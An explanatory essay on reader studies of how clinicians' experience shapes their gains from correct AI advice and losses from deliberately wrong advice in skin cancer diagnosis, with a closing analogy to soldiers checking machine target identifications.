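# Clinician experience and misleading AI advice in skin cancer diagnosis, and what it suggests about soldiers and machine target identification

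## How skin cancer reader studies work and why soldiers enter the discussion

A reader study is an experiment in which clinicians ("readers") diagnose a fixed set of cases whose true diagnoses the researchers already know. In dermatology, the cases are mostly photographs of skin lesions. Many recent studies have clinicians diagnose the cases both with and without advice from an AI system to measure how the advice affects accuracy.

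In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, Tschandl, Rinner, Kittler and colleagues (2020) reported that the least experienced clinicians gain the most from AI advice that is usually right. They also reported that accuracy fell in every experience group, including experts, when experimenters deliberately made the advice wrong.

Soldiers enter the discussion because armed forces are giving some of them a similar job. A decision-support system is software that recommends a diagnosis, a target or an action to a person who makes the decision. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the American Maven Smart System, which uses computer vision to help identify targets and which US Central Command reportedly used extensively in the war against Iran. A soldier who checks such an identification has some training, some evidence to look at, and an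 answer from a machine that may be wrong. If the clinical pattern carried over, the least trained soldiers would gain most from a good system, and training alone would not protect any of them from a bad identification. Whether it does depends partly on what the clinical experiments measured.

### What the readers have to diagnose

A pigmented lesion is a coloured spot or growth on the skin. The colour usually comes from melanin, the skin's brown pigment. The common mole, or melanocytic nevus, is a harmless growth of the cells that make melanin. Melanoma is a cancer of the same cells. Simple surgery can cure melanoma at an early stage, so missing one is a far worse mistake than removing a harmless mole.

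Moles and melanomas are hard to tell apart. Moles are usually symmetrical in colour and structure, while melanomas are usually chaotic (Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler, 2018, *The HAM10000 dataset*). But there are exceptions, and moles come in many variants. Other lesions can also mimic melanoma. One inflamed type of benign keratosis looks so much like melanoma that doctors often remove it to find out what it is.

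Dermoscopy, examination through a lit magnifying lens, helps by showing structures that are hardly visible to the naked eye. Physicians learn to interpret these structures with checklists such as the ABCD rule (asymmetry, border, colour, dermoscopic structures), but *The Possibility of Deep Learning-Based, Computer-Aided Skin Tumor Classifiers* describes the readings as often complex and subjective even after long training.

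The best-known studies use seven diagnostic classes, which come from HAM10000, a public collection of 10,015 dermoscopic images.

| Class | What it is | Typical appearance | Images in HAM10000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | Cancer of the pigment-making cells | Usually chaotic | 1,113 |
| Basal cell carcinoma | Common cancer that rarely spreads but destroys tissue locally | Flat, nodular, pigmented or cystic | 514 |
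| Actinic keratosis and Bowen's disease | Early, non-invasive forms of squamous cell carcinoma | Scaly, usually on sun-damaged skin | 327 |
| Melanocytic nevus | Ordinary mole, benign | Usually symmetrical | 6,705 |
| Benign keratosis | "Senile warts", sun spots and related growths | Varies widely; some mimic melanoma | 1,099 |
| Dermatofibroma | Benign fibrous growth | Fine lines at the edge, white patch in the centre | 115 |
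| Vascular lesion | Angiomas and bleeding into the skin | Red or purple, sharply bounded | 142 |

The top three rows count as malignant in these studies, although some specialists regard actinic keratoses as precursors of cancer. Readers have to name the class because a melanoma and a basal cell carcinoma may need different treatments on different timescales. The seven classes covered more than 95% of the pigmented lesions at the two clinics, in Vienna and Queensland, that supplied the images. The collection contains no unpigmented lesions or blurred photographs.

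### How researchers know the right answer

If a surgeon has removed the lesion, a pathologist can examine it under a microscope. But doctors do not remove every harmless-looking mole, so many benign lesions need some other proof. Tschandl and colleagues (2018) accepted a mole as benign if it had not changed over three follow-up visits or a year and a half. For typical benign lesions with neither tissue nor follow-up, two experts had to independently reach the same unequivocal diagnosis. For some benign keratoses on the face, the team used reflectance confocal microscopy, which images living skin at close to the resolution of single cells.

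Of the 1,511 test images behind the 2020 study, 786 were diagnosed by pathology, 458 by follow-up, 260 by expert agreement and 7 by confocal microscopy. The researchers excluded cases with ambiguous pathology reports. This made the reference diagnoses more reliable, but it also removed lesions on which specialists disagree, where a clinician might rely on advice the most.

Other studies vary. Krakowski, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis*, reviewed twelve of them and found only two with pathology for every image. In a Swiss study by Jahn and colleagues, a diagnosis without pathology counted as true if the participating dermatologist agreed with the two AI tools under test. For anyone interested in misleading advice this is a serious flaw, since a dermatologist who follows two wrong tools goes into the answer key as correct. (The reviewers used only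 that study's tissue-confirmed cases in their pooled analysis.)

### Answer, advice, second answer

In the usual design, the reader diagnoses an image, sees the AI's advice, and then keeps or changes the first answer. In nine of the twelve reviewed studies, the same reader diagnosed each case first without AI and then with it. Tschandl and colleagues (2020) gave readers batches of 28 images, four from each class. Kahn and colleagues used the same sequence for a military task. Participants judged from wing and tail shapes whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or to an adversary, received a recommendation, and then confirmed or revised their identification.

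The advantage is a direct record of switching, meaning any change of the first answer after the advice. Some switches turn a wrong answer into a right one. Others turn a right answer into a wrong one, and when wrong advice is the cause, the reader has given way. Net gain, which is accuracy with advice minus unaided accuracy, is the balance of the two:

net gain = share of cases switched from wrong to right − share switched from right to wrong

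A net gain of 10 percentage points can therefore come from 10 corrections per 100 cases and no new errors, or from 30 corrections and 20 new errors, and this difference is important in a study of bad advice.

Experiments that ask readers to answer before they see the software's advice could understate how far people follow a machine, because a reader who has just committed to an answer may defend it. In a clinic, the software's output may be on the screen before the doctor has formed any view.

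Some teams put a delay between the readings. Ba and colleagues, in the same review, had 18 dermatologists diagnose 400 images, then diagnose them again with AI help two months later. The delay gives readers time to forget their answers, but a diagnosis may then change because of the advice or because a reader's judgment varies from day to day. Lucius and colleagues gave primary care physicians 35 images without help and 35 new ones with it. This prevents readers from remembering their earlier answers, but the comparison is fair only if the two sets are equally hard. Jain and colleagues divided 40 clinicians into two groups that saw the same cases. Each group had assistance on the cases the other group read without it, so every case was read both ways.

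Trials with patients can randomly assign each patient to an examination with or without AI. Comparing the two groups is a good way to test whether AI improves care overall, but it cannot by itself identify the doctors who abandoned a correct diagnosis. Two South Korean teams, led by Han and by Kim, addressed this by having the doctors in the AI group record three diagnoses before seeing the AI's output.

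### Sensitivity and specificity

Accuracy combines two kinds of mistakes with very different consequences, so many studies also report sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of malignant lesions that the reader calls malignant, and specificity is the share of benign lesions that the reader calls benign.

In *Improving diagnostic sensitivity of combined dermoscopy and reflectance confocal microscopy imaging*, one reader assessed 200 lesions, of which 25 were malignant and 175 benign. The reader identified 23 of the 25 malignant lesions, a sensitivity of 92%, and correctly recognized 139 of the 175 benign ones, a specificity of 79%. Overall accuracy was 81%, lower than the 87.5% that calling every lesion benign would have achieved while missing all 25 cancers.

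The mix of cases affects accuracy for the same reason. In the 28-image batches, 12 images were malignant by design, while in HAM10000 about one image in five is. Accuracy on such a batch is useful for comparing readers, but it does not predict how often they would be right in a clinic where most lesions are ordinary moles.

### What the advice looks like

AI advice can be as bare as one suggested diagnosis. Tschandl and colleagues (2020) compared three richer forms, all from the same neural network.

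Multiclass probabilities give the reader a figure for each of the seven diagnoses. The network computes a raw score *z* for each class, and a function called softmax converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

p(class *i*) = exp(*zᵢ*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*)

A display of 48% melanoma and 44% mole shows the reader that the case is close, which the single answer "melanoma" would not. But these numbers are rescaled scores, so a figure of 90% can be taken to mean "right nine times in ten" only if someone has checked the system's figures against how often it was right.

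A malignancy probability reduces the seven classes to two and gives one number, say 84%. That may be enough to decide on a biopsy, but it cannot help a reader choose between melanoma and basal cell carcinoma.

In the similar-images format, the software shows the reader stored images with known diagnoses instead of giving a verdict. The network turns the photograph into a list of numbers, compares it with the lists for the stored images, and retrieves the four closest matches from each of the seven classes. The reader then has to judge which of the 28 pictures the lesion most resembles, so more of the work and judgement is left to the reader.

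### Who counts as experienced

Tschandl and colleagues (2020) asked participants how long they had used dermoscopy and sorted them into five bands, from under one year to over ten. They also recorded profession and set short screening tests, such as separating melanomas from other lesions, to check that participants' skill matched the experience they claimed. Krakowski and colleagues grouped clinicians into dermatologists, residents (doctors still in training) and other medical staff. *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* (2025), which presents the AI model PanDerm, includes one reader study that sorts clinicians into low, medium and high competency and another that separates people with dermatology training from generalists.

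These measures classify different people as experienced. A family doctor who has used a dermatoscope every week for ten years is experienced by years and inexperienced by profession, and a new dermatology trainee may be the reverse. Years of use are also a poor guide to how many melanomas someone has seen or whether anyone corrected their mistakes. Test scores come closest to measuring actual skill. But some low scorers were unlucky and will do better on the next set of images whatever advice they get, so part of their apparent gain may be chance.

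The word "training" is even less precise for soldiers, because it can mean skill at recognising aircraft or knowledge of AI, which are separate. Kahn and colleagues measured both. They recorded accuracy in five practice rounds and built an index that gives equal weight to a person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated output more than its reliability warrants. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject machine advice that is better than one's own judgement. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) define both terms similarly in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*.

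A doctor shows automation bias when she stops examining lesions closely once mediocre software has classified them, as does a radar operator who stops comparing the machine's label with the flight path on the screen. A dermatologist shows algorithm aversion when she overrules software that has a better record than hers on that type of lesion. Kahn and colleagues give a military example of algorithm aversion, the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. According to them, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the output.

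Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a wrong machine recommendation, as when a doctor cuts out a harmless mole because the software labelled it melanoma. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents with the Patriot air-defence missile in 2003, in which an error in an automated aid and a habit of defaulting to the automated settings contributed to three deaths. An omission error is failing to act because the machine raised no alert, as when a doctor sends home a patient with a melanoma that the software did not flag, or a sentry ignores an approaching vehicle because the detection system has not marked it.

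A reader can be misled once without being biased. Suppose a reader is right in 60% of cases, the software is right in 80%, and their mistakes are independent. A reader who always followed the software would gain 20 points, but would still give up a correct answer in 12 cases out of every 100 (60% of the 20 cases in which the software errs). Always following it makes sense for a reader who can't tell which cases those are. Kahn and colleagues count each switch to wrong advice as automation bias, but only in the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against the picture. Without that restriction, the count would include people who had no way of knowing better.

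Reader studies are also better at detecting commission errors (acting on wrong advice) than omission errors (overlooking problems the system failed to flag), because the software produces an output for every image. The nearest equivalent to a missing alert is a low malignancy probability on a real melanoma. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that automation bias has led to both kinds of error in aviation and similar settings. A soldier monitoring a screen for alerts could also make either error, but the answer-first experiment tests mainly for commission errors.

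## Who gains from AI advice that is usually right

Tschandl and colleagues ran their first experiment online from May 2019 to January 2020. They recruited 302 readers in 41 countries through the mailing lists and social media of the International Society of Dermoscopy. Of these, 169 were board-certified dermatologists, 77 were dermatology residents and 38 were general practitioners. The readers completed 512 tests of 28 images each and gave 13,428 ratings. The team dropped any test with fewer correct answers than guessing would produce, and counted only each reader's first five tests so that the most active participants would not dominate the results.

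The network behind the advice classified 80.3% of the test images correctly. The team tested four displays. Three presented the network's output as multiclass probabilities, a malignancy probability or similar images. The fourth looked like the multiclass probabilities but showed how 511 human readers had split their votes in an earlier study.

Multiclass probabilities raised accuracy from 63.6% to 77.0%, a gain of 13.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 11.5 to 15.2). The human votes also improved accuracy, but the malignancy probability and the similar images did not.

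The malignancy probability likely didn't help because readers had to name one of seven classes. They did respond to it, though, and when they switched between benign and malignant answers, their average threshold was below 25%, which is sensibly cautious.

The similar images took too much effort to use. Readers spent an average of 16.5 seconds on them, compared with 4.6 seconds on the multiclass probabilities, and enlarged fewer of the pictures as they went on. In *Human and artificial intelligence make a great team*, Tschandl, Rinner and Kittler attribute this to the laziness of human minds.

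With the multiclass probabilities, readers were about as accurate as the network, at 77.0% against 77.7%. The network's figure is its average accuracy across classes, which is the fair comparison because each batch held equal numbers of every class. The paper claims that humans and AI together beat either alone, but that claim seems to rest on a separate calculation, which combined the votes of three to five readers with the network's probabilities. This combination was 81.0% accurate, compared with 76.9% for the network alone and 73.7% for the groups of readers without it.

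The gain also depended heavily on the disease. It was largest for actinic keratosis and Bowen's disease, at 31.5 points, though only 43 images showed these lesions.

### Experience and confidence

Readers with more dermoscopy experience tended to gain less, but the relation was weak. The correlation between experience and net gain was r = −0.18, so experience accounted for about 3% (r²) of the variation in net gain.

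Noise probably explains some of this weakness. If the four displays had equal shares of the ratings, each reader gave only about 11 answers with multiclass probabilities, so one corrected answer raised that reader's net gain by about 9 percentage points. Scores this imprecise would make even a strong relation look weaker, so the true one may be stronger than 3% suggests.

The least experienced readers changed 26.0% of their first answers, and experts with over ten years' experience changed 14.7%. At every level of experience, nearly all changes were to the network's top-ranked diagnosis. Readers who kept a different answer had usually chosen the diagnosis that the network ranked second or third. Readers switched more often when the network gave their own diagnosis a much lower probability than its top-ranked one.

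Experts gained a net 13.4 points from AI advice when they were unsure and lost a net 0.7 points when they were confident. When the network's top diagnosis differed from theirs, they switched in 53.9% of cases if unsure and 29.8% if confident. The least experienced readers tended to accept contradicting advice even when they were confident.

Tschandl and colleagues conclude that a confident expert should ignore the AI or leave it off, but the evidence for this is weak. Only 15 of the 302 readers had more than ten years of experience, and the confidence interval around −0.7 runs from −6.8 to 5.4, so the data fit either a modest benefit or a modest harm.

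The team inferred readers' confidence from response time instead of asking them, and counted an answer as confident if it came faster than that reader's average. But people answer quickly when a lesion is easy as well as when they feel sure, and an expert who is already right about an easy lesion has nothing to gain from advice. Part of the "confidence" effect may therefore be the difference between easy and hard images, so it would be risky to turn it into a rule for doctors who feel sure about a hard case.

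### What the pooled studies add

In their 2024 meta-analysis, Krakowski and colleagues pooled ten of the twelve studies they had reviewed. The other two did not supply the necessary counts. Across all clinicians, AI assistance raised sensitivity from 74.8% to 81.1% and specificity from 81.5% to 86.1%. Every experience group improved on both measures:

| Group | Studies | Sensitivity alone | Sensitivity with AI | Specificity alone | Specificity with AI |
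|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists | 7 | 81.8% | 86.5% | 79.2% | 87.2% |
| Residents | 6 | 77.8% | 85.4% | 80.1% | 87.6% |
| Other medical professionals | 4 | 66.3% | 79.3% | 70.1% | 80.9% |

The bottom row covers general practitioners, other specialists, nurse practitioners and medical students. Their sensitivity rose by 13 points, compared with about 5 for dermatologists. Tschandl and colleagues reported the same pattern, but their experiment is one of the ten pooled studies, so the pooled result is only partly independent confirmation.

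With AI assistance, non-dermatologists had a sensitivity of 79.3%, compared with 81.8% for dermatologists working alone, and a slightly higher specificity. Krakowski and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups. This is weak evidence that they perform equally well, because only four studies included non-dermatologists and the confidence interval for their assisted sensitivity runs from 71.0% to 85.7%. It is therefore unclear whether a health service that replaced dermatologists with AI-assisted family doctors would miss more cancers.

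The rows also can't be compared directly, because each draws on a different set of studies, with different lesions, AI tools and questions. In the five studies that asked only whether a lesion was malignant, AI raised sensitivity from 73.0% to 84.2% but barely changed specificity (78.4% to 79.6%). In studies where clinicians had to name a diagnosis, both measures rose.

### A stronger model on the same platform

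*A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* tested the pattern again with a newer model, PanDerm. In August and September 2024, 41 clinicians answered 3,320 questions, first alone and then with the model's multiclass probabilities. Overall accuracy rose from 69% to 80%. The 11 clinicians with low experience gained 17 percentage points, the 21 with medium experience gained 12, and the 9 with high experience gained 6.

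This gradient is steeper and cleaner than the one from 2020, perhaps because of how the team defined experience. Everyone had to complete three introductory levels before the study began. The team grouped readers by their scores on those levels rather than by years of practice, labeling the bottom quarter "low" and the top quarter "high". Because the grouping used a separate, earlier test, bad luck on that test did not affect the measured gain.

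However, the study is closely related to the 2020 experiment. Both used the same online platform and pool of test images, and Tschandl and Kittler were on both teams. The agreement shows that the result holds with a different model and different readers, but it provides little evidence about other images or settings. The 6-point figure is also rough, because the top group had only nine people.

A second experiment in the same paper used ordinary photographs of 128 skin conditions. Seventeen generalists and 20 people with dermatology training each listed up to three diagnoses. With PanDerm's suggestions, the share of lists containing the right answer rose by 16.5 percentage points among generalists and 10.3 among the dermatology group. Generalists changed their diagnosis in 28.6% of cases and the dermatology group in 12.9%, close to the figures for novices and experts in 2020.

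The assisted clinicians did not outperform the software in either experiment. PanDerm alone scored 81% on the pigmented lesions, against 80% for clinicians using it. On the 128 conditions, it did clearly better alone, with 3.6 on a four-point scale against 3.08 for the assisted clinicians. The researchers see this as clinicians using the advice selectively and keeping their independence, but that interpretation is generous because the clinicians were turning down correct diagnoses.

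### Specialists, family doctors and skin tone

*Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (Groh, Badri and colleagues, 2024), the largest comparison of specialists with generalists, has less clear-cut results. The study included 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care doctors from 39 countries, along with residents and other physicians. The cases were 364 photographs of 46 diseases that look inflammatory, such as eczema, Lyme disease and a lymphoma of the skin. Few of these diseases are cancers, so the study bears on skin cancer only indirectly.

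Doctors typed up to three diagnoses into a box, a much harder task than picking one of seven labels. They then saw one suggestion from the AI, which they could add to their list, put first or ignore. On the eight main diseases, dermatologists' leading diagnosis was right 27% of the time without help and 36% with it, compared with 13% and 22% for primary-care doctors.

Primary-care doctors and dermatologists both gained 9 percentage points. Relative to where they started, primary-care doctors improved by 69% and dermatologists by 33%, so it is accurate to say either that the less expert group gained about twice as much or that both gained the same. The percentage-point gain matters more for patients, because 9 more people in every 100 get the right leading diagnosis from either group.

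The AI's top answer in this comparison was correct in only 47% of cases, though this was still far better than the doctors did. Groh and colleagues also built an artificially improved version by replacing 65% of the AI's wrong answers with correct ones, which raised its accuracy to 84%. Primary-care doctors using the ordinary system were still 5 percentage points less accurate than unaided dermatologists, but with the improved version they were 4 points more accurate. Whether AI assistance can make up for missing training therefore depends a good deal on how accurate the AI is.

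When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell by only 1.2 points in both groups, too little to distinguish from chance. This offers limited reassurance because the doctors had few correct answers to lose. They also saw the true diagnosis after every image, which gave them a chance to learn how far to trust the system. Doctors in a clinic rarely get feedback that fast.

The photographs covered light and dark skin almost evenly. Before any advice, doctors' leading diagnoses were right 4 points less often on dark skin. The AI was about equally accurate on both, yet its suggestions widened the gap by 5 points among primary-care doctors and did not significantly widen it among dermatologists. Groh and colleagues suggest that the advice prompts doctors to consider diseases they then have to rule out, and that generalists know less about what they can rule out on dark skin. So AI advice can help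 generalists on average but help them less with some patients. The skin cancer studies provide little evidence on this because darker skin was underrepresented in the datasets behind them, as Krakowski and colleagues note.

Screen layout mattered about as much as the AI's advice. Groh and colleagues randomly varied the order of three buttons. When the button for putting the AI's suggestion first was at the bottom, assisted accuracy was 12 percentage points lower among dermatologists and 7 points lower among primary-care doctors.

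### Experience predicts gain less well in radiology

The pattern is inconsistent among radiologists who read images with AI help. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, a systematic review, found several studies in which less experienced readers benefited more. In one study of lung nodules, readers with under five years of experience reached similar sensitivity to those with ten or more. But many of the experience groups in the reviewed studies had only one reader.

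*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, a much larger study, examined 140 radiologists reading chest X-rays. AI's effect varied widely among them, and some did worse with it. Years of experience, specialization in chest imaging and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict who would gain. This is compatible with the skin studies, despite the apparent conflict, because an average difference between groups can be real even when experience is a poor guide to individuals, as it is with a correlation of −0.18.

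AI can reduce the differences between junior and senior clinicians without eliminating them. *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures*, a meta-analysis, found that junior clinicians using AI still performed worse than senior clinicians using AI after adjusting for the type of scan.

*Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a study from Singapore, found that AI advice most improved the sensitivity of senior residents, the middle group in experience. Their sensitivity rose by 8.7 percentage points, compared with 4.7 for junior residents and 2.0 for consultants, whose gain was not significant. Senior residents also had the lowest sensitivity before they saw the advice, at 55.4% compared with 56.9% for junior residents. Gains were larger where starting sensitivity was lower and did not follow seniority,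 so experience may be the wrong factor to examine.

### Novices have more room to improve

A clinician who is already right 90% of the time can improve by at most 10 percentage points, while one who is right half the time can improve by up to 50. Novices might therefore gain more from AI advice even if they treat it exactly as experts do.

Rewriting net gain in terms of unaided accuracy shows why:

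net gain = (1 − *a*) × *c* − *a* × *g*

where *a* is unaided accuracy, *c* is the share of wrong first answers that the reader corrects after the advice, and *g* is the share of right first answers that the reader gives up. Suppose every reader corrects half of the wrong answers and gives up 5% of the right ones. A reader with an unaided accuracy of 50% gains 25 points and loses 2.5, for a net gain of 22.5. A reader who starts at 80% gains 10 and loses 4, for a net gain of 6. The two behave identically, and the weaker one gains almost four times as much.

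The pooled figures from Krakowski and colleagues give a rough estimate of the share of each group's errors that disappeared with AI advice. False alarms fell by 38% among dermatologists, 38% among residents and 36% among the other professionals. By this measure the groups benefited about equally, and the non-dermatologists gained more in specificity only because they had more false alarms to begin with. Missed cancers fell by 26%, 34% and 39% respectively, so the less trained groups still gained more in sensitivity, but the confidence intervals are wide enough that this difference could be chance.

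Groh and colleagues' data show the same pattern. With the AI's suggestion counted as an extra entry on each doctor's list of diagnoses, the share of lists with the right answer rose from 37% to 60% for dermatologists and from 17% to 47% for primary-care doctors. Primary-care doctors gained more percentage points (30, compared with 23 for dermatologists), but the share of lists without the right answer fell by about 36% in both groups.

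Specialists can also gain a lot when the images are hard for them. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of artificial intelligence versus clinicians* (Salinas, Sepúlveda and colleagues, 2024) lists a German study by Maron and colleagues in which 12 dermatologists had to tell melanomas from moles. Their sensitivity was only 59.4% without AI and rose to 74.6% with it. This 15-point gain is larger than the pooled gain of the non-dermatologists.

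How much a reader can improve also depends on how accurate the software is. Software that is right 80% of the time cannot usually raise a reader's accuracy far above 80%, so the possible gain is better judged by how far the reader trails the software than by how far the reader falls short of 100%. Across the studies of dermoscopic images that Salinas and colleagues pooled, AI had a sensitivity of 92.5% and generalists 64.6%. In the comparison with expert dermatologists, AI had 86.3% and the experts 84.2%, so the experts had little to learn from it.

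Doctors who start with low accuracy do not always catch up with the software, though. In *Deep Neural Frameworks Improve the Accuracy of General Practitioners*, by Lucius and colleagues, general practitioners had 45 seconds per image to choose among seven diagnoses. According to Salinas and colleagues, they scored 17% without help, barely above the 14% expected from guessing, and 42% with help. The software alone scored 77%. These doctors gained more than almost anyone else in the literature, but they closed less than half of the gap to the software.

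None of the skin studies fully controls for how much room each reader had to improve. Tschandl and colleagues plotted each reader's net gain against unaided accuracy and marked the maximum possible gain, but they calculated both net gain and unaided accuracy from the same first answers. A reader who misses a few easy images by mistake scores low unaided and can then get them right on the second attempt, with or without good advice. A proper test would compare novices and experts on images that the two groups get right equally often.

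The finding is still useful despite the objection, because if family doctors gain more from starting out less accurate, their patients still benefit. But the objection does change what one should expect in other settings. The quantity to measure is people's accuracy at the task relative to that of the system advising them, and years of service are a poor substitute for it.

Novices changed more of their answers, but the objection also makes this weaker evidence that they are more compliant. They were wrong more often, so a good system disagreed with them more often. They were also ready to accept contradicting advice when they felt confident, which is better evidence of a real difference in behaviour.

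### A second look

Readers who diagnose the same image twice may improve just because they looked again. The 2020 experiment controls for much of this, because readers also took a second look when they saw the malignancy probability or the similar images, and their accuracy did not rise. Looking again therefore seems unlikely to explain the 13-point gain with another display. A second round with no display would have been a better control, because an unhelpful display could have distracted readers and cancelled a small benefit from looking again.

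A Korean study by Lee and colleagues, also in the tables of both reviews, further separates the effect of AI advice from that of looking again with more information. Twenty dermatologists, 20 residents and 20 primary-care doctors judged whether 100 lesions were moles or acral melanomas, which grow on the palms and soles. They first saw the images alone, then two weeks later with information about the patient, and after another two weeks with the AI's advice as well. Accuracy rose from 74.7% to 79.0% with the patient information and to 86.9% with the AI's advice. Less experienced readers improved more. The AI round was the third time readers saw the images, so practice may explain a little of the final 8-point gain.

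In the study by Lucius and colleagues, where the assisted round used new images, accuracy still rose by 25 points.

### Volunteers and missing patients

Almost everyone in the big online studies chose to take part. Tschandl, Rinner and Kittler say they turned diagnosis into a game to attract as many experts as possible. The PanDerm team emailed active users of the same platform. Groh and colleagues offered a small payment and designed their experiment to be fun.

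Clinicians who diagnose moles on a phone in their spare time may be more open to AI than their colleagues, which would inflate the gains. But general practitioners on a dermoscopy society's mailing list probably know more about moles than most, which would leave them less room to improve. The screening tests in the 2020 experiment measured skill and could not correct for either problem. The randomized trials with patients are closer to ordinary practice, because the doctors examined people who had come to the hospital about a suspicious lesion.

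Most of these experiments also leave out the patient. A doctor in a clinic can ask whether a spot has grown, feel it and compare it with the patient's other moles. Half of the twelve studies that Krakowski and colleagues reviewed gave readers some clinical information, and few combined it with dermoscopic images. If such information makes doctors more accurate on their own, AI can add less. In the study by Lee and colleagues, the patient information mainly reduced false alarms, raising specificity from 69.5% to 76.4%. The AI's advice then raised it to 85.0%, so AI still helped after the patient information was added, at least for one kind of lesion.

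Tschandl and colleagues tested AI advice in conditions closer to a consultation, with eight dermatologists and three residents who had earlier examined the patients in person. The team showed them the cases again, without telling them they had seen these patients before, along with the patient's age and sex, the site of the lesion and, where available, wider photographs. With the AI's advice, correct diagnoses rose from 55.6% to 75.0%. In 7 of 45 decisions about benign lesions, the doctors switched from cutting the lesion out to monitoring it. All of the lesions had been suspicious enough for someone to remove, so these cases were harder than the moles a clinic usually sees. Eleven doctors are also too few to show whether the residents gained more than the specialists.

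## Experiments that gave clinicians deliberately wrong advice

On 15 January 2020, the day their first experiment closed, Tschandl and colleagues opened a second one to test the effects of wrong advice. Diagnostic software can fail on images unlike those it was trained on or, less probably, because someone has tampered with its input. The team imitated such failures with planted wrong advice, meaning advice that experimenters deliberately make incorrect without telling participants which cases they have altered.

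The experiment ran for five weeks and had 155 readers. Each test contained 17 images, which the reader diagnosed first alone and then with the network's probability for each diagnosis. Seven images, one from each diagnostic class, came with the network's unaltered output. Eight were dermoscopic photographs that patients had taken of their own skin for a telemedicine study. The last two came with altered output. Where the network had favoured the right diagnosis, the team swapped its probabilities so that a random wrong diagnosis had the highest one. For example, if the network had given melanoma 85% and a vascular lesion 1%, the reader might see 1% for melanoma and 85% for a vascular lesion.

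The median reader gained 9.5 percentage points with genuine output and lost 6.3 with altered output. Tschandl and colleagues reported that readers at every level of experience were liable to do worse than they would have alone.

### How much the result for experts can bear

Chance is very unlikely to explain the overall loss, but there is much less evidence about experts. Only 14 readers had more than ten years' experience, compared with about 65 who had less than one. Each test included two altered images, so 14 experts taking it once would have given 28 answers on those images. Some readers must have taken it more than once, because two images can't produce a score of −6.3%. The significance test also pools all the readers, about four in ten of whom were in the least experienced group. The experiment therefore gives some reason to think that experts are not immune, but it doesn't show how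 their losses compare with those of novices.

The median loss was 6.3 points, so half of the readers lost that much or less, and the harm may have fallen mainly on a minority who often followed the software.

It is hard to say whether the altered advice was more or less misleading than a real mistake. Calling a melanoma a mole is the most dangerous error, but a random choice among the six wrong classes gives "mole" only one time in six. Other labels would have been easy to reject, since few dermatologists would accept that a brown, irregular patch is a vascular lesion. In this respect the experiment probably understates the danger.

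The probabilities on the screen have the opposite effect. After the swap, the wrong diagnosis was shown with the probability the network had given to the right one, and readers were more likely to switch when the software rated its top diagnosis as much more probable than their own. A network's own errors may come with more evenly spread probabilities, which would give a careful reader some warning that the planted errors did not.

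### Fifty general practitioners and a fictitious AI

A pilot study from London found a much larger loss. Micocci, Borsci and colleagues (2021), in *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, showed 50 general practitioners ten skin lesions, each with a short description of the patient. The doctors chose a diagnosis and a management plan, saw a verdict that the researchers had written for a fictitious AI system, and then kept or changed their answers. About three quarters of the doctors had less than five years' experience, and 70% had not used a dermatoscope in the past year.

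The AI's advice was right for eight lesions and wrong for two. With correct advice, the share of right diagnoses rose from 73.6% to 86.8% on five everyday lesions and from 37.5% to 54% on three harder ones. On the two lesions with wrong advice, the share fell from 46% to 22%.

In one of those two cases, the AI classified a malignant lesion as benign. The share of doctors who chose the correct management plan fell from 76% before they saw the AI's classification to 46% afterwards, a net drop of 15 among the 50 doctors. In the other case, the AI classified a benign lesion as malignant, and the share fell from 32% to 4%.

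The paper's best-known figure is that only 10% of the doctors correctly disagreed with the wrong diagnoses. The team calculated an index for each doctor from correct and incorrect decisions before and after the wrong advice, and called the five doctors who scored above zero "resilient". More than half of the first diagnoses on these two lesions were already wrong, and a doctor who started out wrong and then agreed with the software had no right answer to give up, so the figure does not mean that 90% gave one up. The accuracy figures are a better measure of how often doctors gave way. Doctors abandoned at least 24 of every 46 diagnoses they had first got right, or at least 52%. The true figure is higher if any of them moved from a wrong diagnosis to the right one against the AI's advice.

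Doctors who regularly used a dermatoscope resisted the wrong advice better, as did those who were more confident in their dermatology. A third of the group had recently attended a dermatology course, but this made no clear difference. Regular practice may protect doctors in a way that an occasional course does not, but a comparison between five doctors and 45 can't establish this.

All of the pilot's findings about wrong advice come from two pictures, and a different pair could have given a very different result. The doctors also knew they were in a simulation with no patient at risk, which may have made them less careful.

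Averaged over all ten lesions, correct diagnoses still rose from about 57% to 64%, even though a fifth of the advice was wrong and most doctors yielded to the wrong advice. However, this average counts a missed cancer the same as a needless referral.

### Separating the loss from the tendency to give way

The earlier formula for net gain subtracts the right answers that readers give up from the wrong ones that they correct. Both depend on how often the software is wrong as well as on how the reader responds, and a longer version separates the two:

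net gain = (1 − *a*) × *r* × *u* − *a* × *w* × *g*

As before, *a* is unaided accuracy. When the reader's first answer is wrong, *r* is the chance that the advice is right, and *u* is the chance that the reader then adopts it. When the first answer is right, *w* is the chance that the advice is wrong, and *g* is now the chance that the reader then follows it. The formula leaves out readers who drop a right answer that the software supports or who find the right answer despite wrong advice, but both cases are rare.

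If the advice is always wrong, *r* is 0 and *w* is 1, so the formula reduces to a loss of *a* × *g*.

Take an invented novice who is right half the time and gives way in 60% of the cases where wrong advice contradicts a right answer. The novice loses 0.5 × 0.6, or 30 percentage points. An expert who is right 80% of the time and gives way in 30% of such cases loses 0.8 × 0.3, or 24 points. The two losses look similar, although the novice is twice as easy to mislead. The expert has more right answers to lose, which makes up for most of the difference in resistance. (The expert is still far more accurate after the bad advice, at 56% against 20%.)

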